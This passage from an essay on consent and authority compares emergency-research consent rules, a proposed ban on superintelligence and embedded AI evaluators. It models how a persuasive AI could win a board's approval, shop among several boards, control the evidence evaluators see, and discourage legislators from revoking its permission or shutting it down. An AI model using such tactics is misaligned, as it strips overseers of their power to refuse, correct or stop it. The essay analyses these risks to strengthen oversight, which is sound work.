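4. When a patient arrives, researchers try to reach a legal representative while the treatment could still work, and ask for consent if they can. If no representative is available, they try to reach another family member and ask whether he or she objects.
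5. An independent committee monitors the data during the trial.
6. As soon as feasible, someone tells the patient, or a representative or relative, about the trial and explains that the patient can leave at any time without penalty. Researchers publish the results afterwards.

A relative may speak for the patient, who also has the right to withdraw later. But the patient cannot refuse beforehand, and withdrawing doesn't remove the drug from his body. The rule requires consultation with his community but not its agreement.

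A waiver from the US Department of Health and Human Services has almost the same conditions as the FDA's rule. But UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* notes that the department's waiver excludes prisoners and pregnant women, while the FDA's rule doesn't. Excluding prisoners fits the department's caution about their consent to other research, although an unconscious prisoner is no more open to pressure than any other unconscious person.

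### Three reasons that can disagree

An institution might have authority over someone because it does what he would have agreed to. Enoch has defended the view that such hypothetical consent can sometimes take the place of actual consent, which *Flawed Consent* calls much more controversial than the idea that consent can be tacit. Enoch's 2017 paper distinguishes two things people want from autonomy: having the last word, and living in line with their deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can help with the second, but it doesn't give the last word to someone who wants it.

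An institution might instead have authority because it protects people's interests. Rost discusses the legal scholar Evan Fox-Decent's theory that a state's authority comes from its duty to act for its people, much as a trustee acts for a beneficiary. The people needn't have chosen the trustee, but they must be able to end the arrangement.

The remaining justification is that the institution represents a public entitled to decide together. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whom Rost also discusses, bases democratic authority on equality, arguing that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise.

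These justifications can lead to different conclusions about the same patient. Suppose Yusuf's heart stops in a town where researchers are testing a new drug. About 20% of patients survive with standard treatment, and early evidence suggests that 25% would survive with the drug. The trial assigns half of its patients to standard treatment and half to the drug. Yusuf once told his daughter that he never wanted an untested drug, but the town's residents have voted for the trial because they want better treatment for everyone in future.

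| Reason for the institution's authority | What it supports | Yusuf's estimated chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| It does what he would have agreed to | Standard treatment | 20% |
| It protects his interests | The new drug | 25% |
| It speaks for the town | The trial | 22.5% |

The emergency-research rule combines all three. It requires a possible benefit to the patient, consultation with the community, and a chance for relatives to object, so in practice Yusuf's treatment may depend on whether his daughter answers her phone.

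Hypothetical consent is the least stable of these justifications when the person asking is very persuasive, because what someone would have agreed to depends on who would have asked. With 50 presentations to choose from, Grace's adviser could have got her to accept 92% of bad investments. An institution that asked only whether she would have said yes to him would approve nearly all of those investments. It has to ask what she would have said, after time to think, to an honest adviser without that power, and someone has to choose those conditions.

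A very capable system might also know Yusuf's interests better than any board, but knowing the best answer doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that it does.

### Public support as a condition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would remain until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

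Scientists would therefore judge whether superintelligence was safe, and the public would decide whether they wanted it. This would give the public more power than the emergency-research rule does, because under that rule a trial can go ahead even if the consultation went badly.

But the statement doesn't specify which public must agree or how to measure its support. The institute's launch release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says companies lack "broad public consent". An opinion poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could each give a different answer on whether they have it. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with its position and 5% support for the status quo. It is unclear whether 64% support for building superintelligence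 in a later poll would be strong enough.

Signatures can't settle the question either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 soon after the launch, and Rost's 2026 paper reports over 133,000. Both figures count only people who chose to sign, so they don't measure what everyone else wants.

Some politicians have taken up the proposal. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that on 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to ban superintelligence.

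The American government had meanwhile chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, they committed to internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, outside assessments, and a board committee to receive the reports. None of these commitments requires public support. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus's summary of one part of the deal: "We agree not to give the public a voice."

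If the public voted before anyone built a superintelligence, the system couldn't argue its own case, which is an advantage, though weaker systems and the companies that own them could still argue for it. In the persuasion experiments, AI's effect on political opinions mostly faded within months, so lawmakers could require public support to last, for example by holding two votes a year apart. A company could still keep campaigning between the votes.

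### Evaluators inside AI companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether models and training processes are sound. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, committed to the plan at once, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

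Negotiations over what evaluators could publish were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports.

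Later that week, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space at the company and access to its internal systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need the company's approval to publish.

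Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

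OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months. They can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise, because the projects are short, access is limited, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

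In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. He still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi supports audits of risk assessments but asks who would carry out the audits and decide whether the assessments were good enough.

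Even with complete access, evaluators would be checking a system, not authorising its actions. If METR confirmed that Anthropic had followed every safety practice it claims to follow, that would be useful evidence about the company, but METR would not have given permission on anyone's behalf. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual process as one in which the developer decides whether to release a model, informed by evaluations.

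| Arrangement | Who decides | Can they stop the act? | Can they withdraw permission later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate decision | An appointed person, relative or guardian | Yes | Yes, until treatment is complete |
| Emergency research | A review board, with a physician's agreement | Yes | Yes, and participants can leave |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Yes, if it became law | Not specified |
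| Embedded evaluators | The company | No | They give no permission to withdraw |

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors belong to agencies that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish its findings. Amodei's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, it says governments should have the power to step in when companies deploy seriously risky AI. An agency with that power could refuse permission based on evidence from evaluators.

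### Whether a board is harder to persuade

The members of a review board are human, so a system that can persuade Yusuf can presumably persuade them too. The persuasion experiments tested conversations with one person at a time and don't measure how a committee would respond. A simple model can still show when having several members helps. Suppose a system seeks a five-person board's approval for a harmful proposal, and its chance of persuading each member is the same and independent.

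| Chance of winning over each member | Chance that a majority approves | Chance that all five approve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

A board that decides by majority vote protects people better than a single member could, as long as the system has less than a 50% chance of persuading each member. Above 50%, the board is easier to persuade than one person, because a lone sceptic is outvoted. As the system becomes steadily more persuasive, protection therefore falls much faster around the 50% point than it would with a single member.

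Requiring unanimity helps at every level in the table, but it also blocks good proposals. If each of five members independently approves a good proposal 80% of the time, all five approve it only 33% of the time. Unanimity also adds no protection if each argument convinces either all the members or none, as with safeguards that fail together.

A system could also try several boards. If it has a 17% chance of persuading each board that must decide unanimously, it has about an 84% chance of persuading at least one out of ten. The Code of Federal Regulations makes this harder in emergency research. A board that refuses a trial must explain why in writing, and the sponsor must pass the explanation on to the FDA and to any other board that considers a substantially equivalent trial. The next board can still approve the trial, but it will know why the earlier one refused.

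Other advantages of an institution don't depend on its members being harder to persuade. A board can study a trial months before anyone's heart stops, when nobody is frightened or in pain. It can require animal studies, which persuasion can't replace, and the committee monitoring a trial sees how many patients die. The emergency-research rule also makes refusal the default, since the board must document each finding before the trial can start. A board that stopped reading applications would therefore still protect people, provided it also stopped approving them.

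A board member who can't find the flaw in an argument can also vote no. An individual can refuse too, but Yusuf may feel rude or foolish rejecting an explanation he can't fault. A board can adopt a rule in advance that a good argument is never enough without independent evidence, and its members can then give that rule as their reason for refusing.

### When these advantages disappear

Time helps a board only if its members spend some of it away from the system. A month of daily conversations with a persuasive system might leave the board less independent. Delay can also harm people who need treatment, and it offers little protection if the company can go ahead before the board decides.

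A board loses its separate source of information when the system or its owner controls the evidence. Apollo's researchers depend partly on OpenAI to confirm what its employees tell them. Even honest test results may cover too little. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from them about a model's behaviour outside the settings tested. If a board can't judge the evidence, its other checks may fail at the same time, as in Rost's argument about oversight.

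The power to revoke permission is the most valuable protection against a board's mistakes, because the board doesn't need to be right the first time. But Rost warns that if the gap in ability is very wide, a system would understand legislators far better than they understood it, and could use that understanding to discourage them from revoking its permission. Rost therefore argues that shutting a system down must never require more ability than the people with the power to do so have. A hospital meets this condition if it can return to human surgeons tomorrow, but not if it dismissed them ten years ago.

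Some permissions can't be revoked. A board can stop enrolling patients in a trial, but it can't reverse a death. A public that lifted a ban on superintelligence might be unable to reimpose it once a system existed that could resist. Waiting for better evidence is worth more in such cases because people may not be able to change their decision later.

### People who never agreed

A group's vote in favour doesn't count as consent from the people who voted no, because they have released nobody from any duty. If an institution may act anyway, it must be justified by something other than their consent, such as the fairness of the vote or the harm of doing nothing.

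The strength of that justification depends on what people are deciding. Yusuf's body is his own, and his neighbours can't vote to use it for research that couldn't help him. The emergency-research rule partly respects this by requiring a possible direct benefit to him. Researchers could respect it further by letting townspeople register a refusal in advance.

When people share something, they can't each get a different decision about it. A town's dam affects everyone downstream, and if each resident could veto it, one objector could keep the whole town without water. A vote is a reasonable way to decide, although the people whose homes would flood still have a complaint. The town can answer part of that complaint by hearing them first, compensating them, and letting them appeal to a court. Its answer is weaker for a minority that loses every vote and bears most of the burdens.

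The decision to build superintelligence resembles the decision to build the dam, because nobody can opt out of living in a world that contains it. Rost cites researchers who argue that developing it without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. Taken literally, this would forbid superintelligence forever, because billions of people cannot consent unanimously. Giving everyone at risk a voice is more workable, but no national legislature can do it. British voters could authorise a British company to take risks with Britain, but people in Kenya and Peru would face the same danger without a vote.
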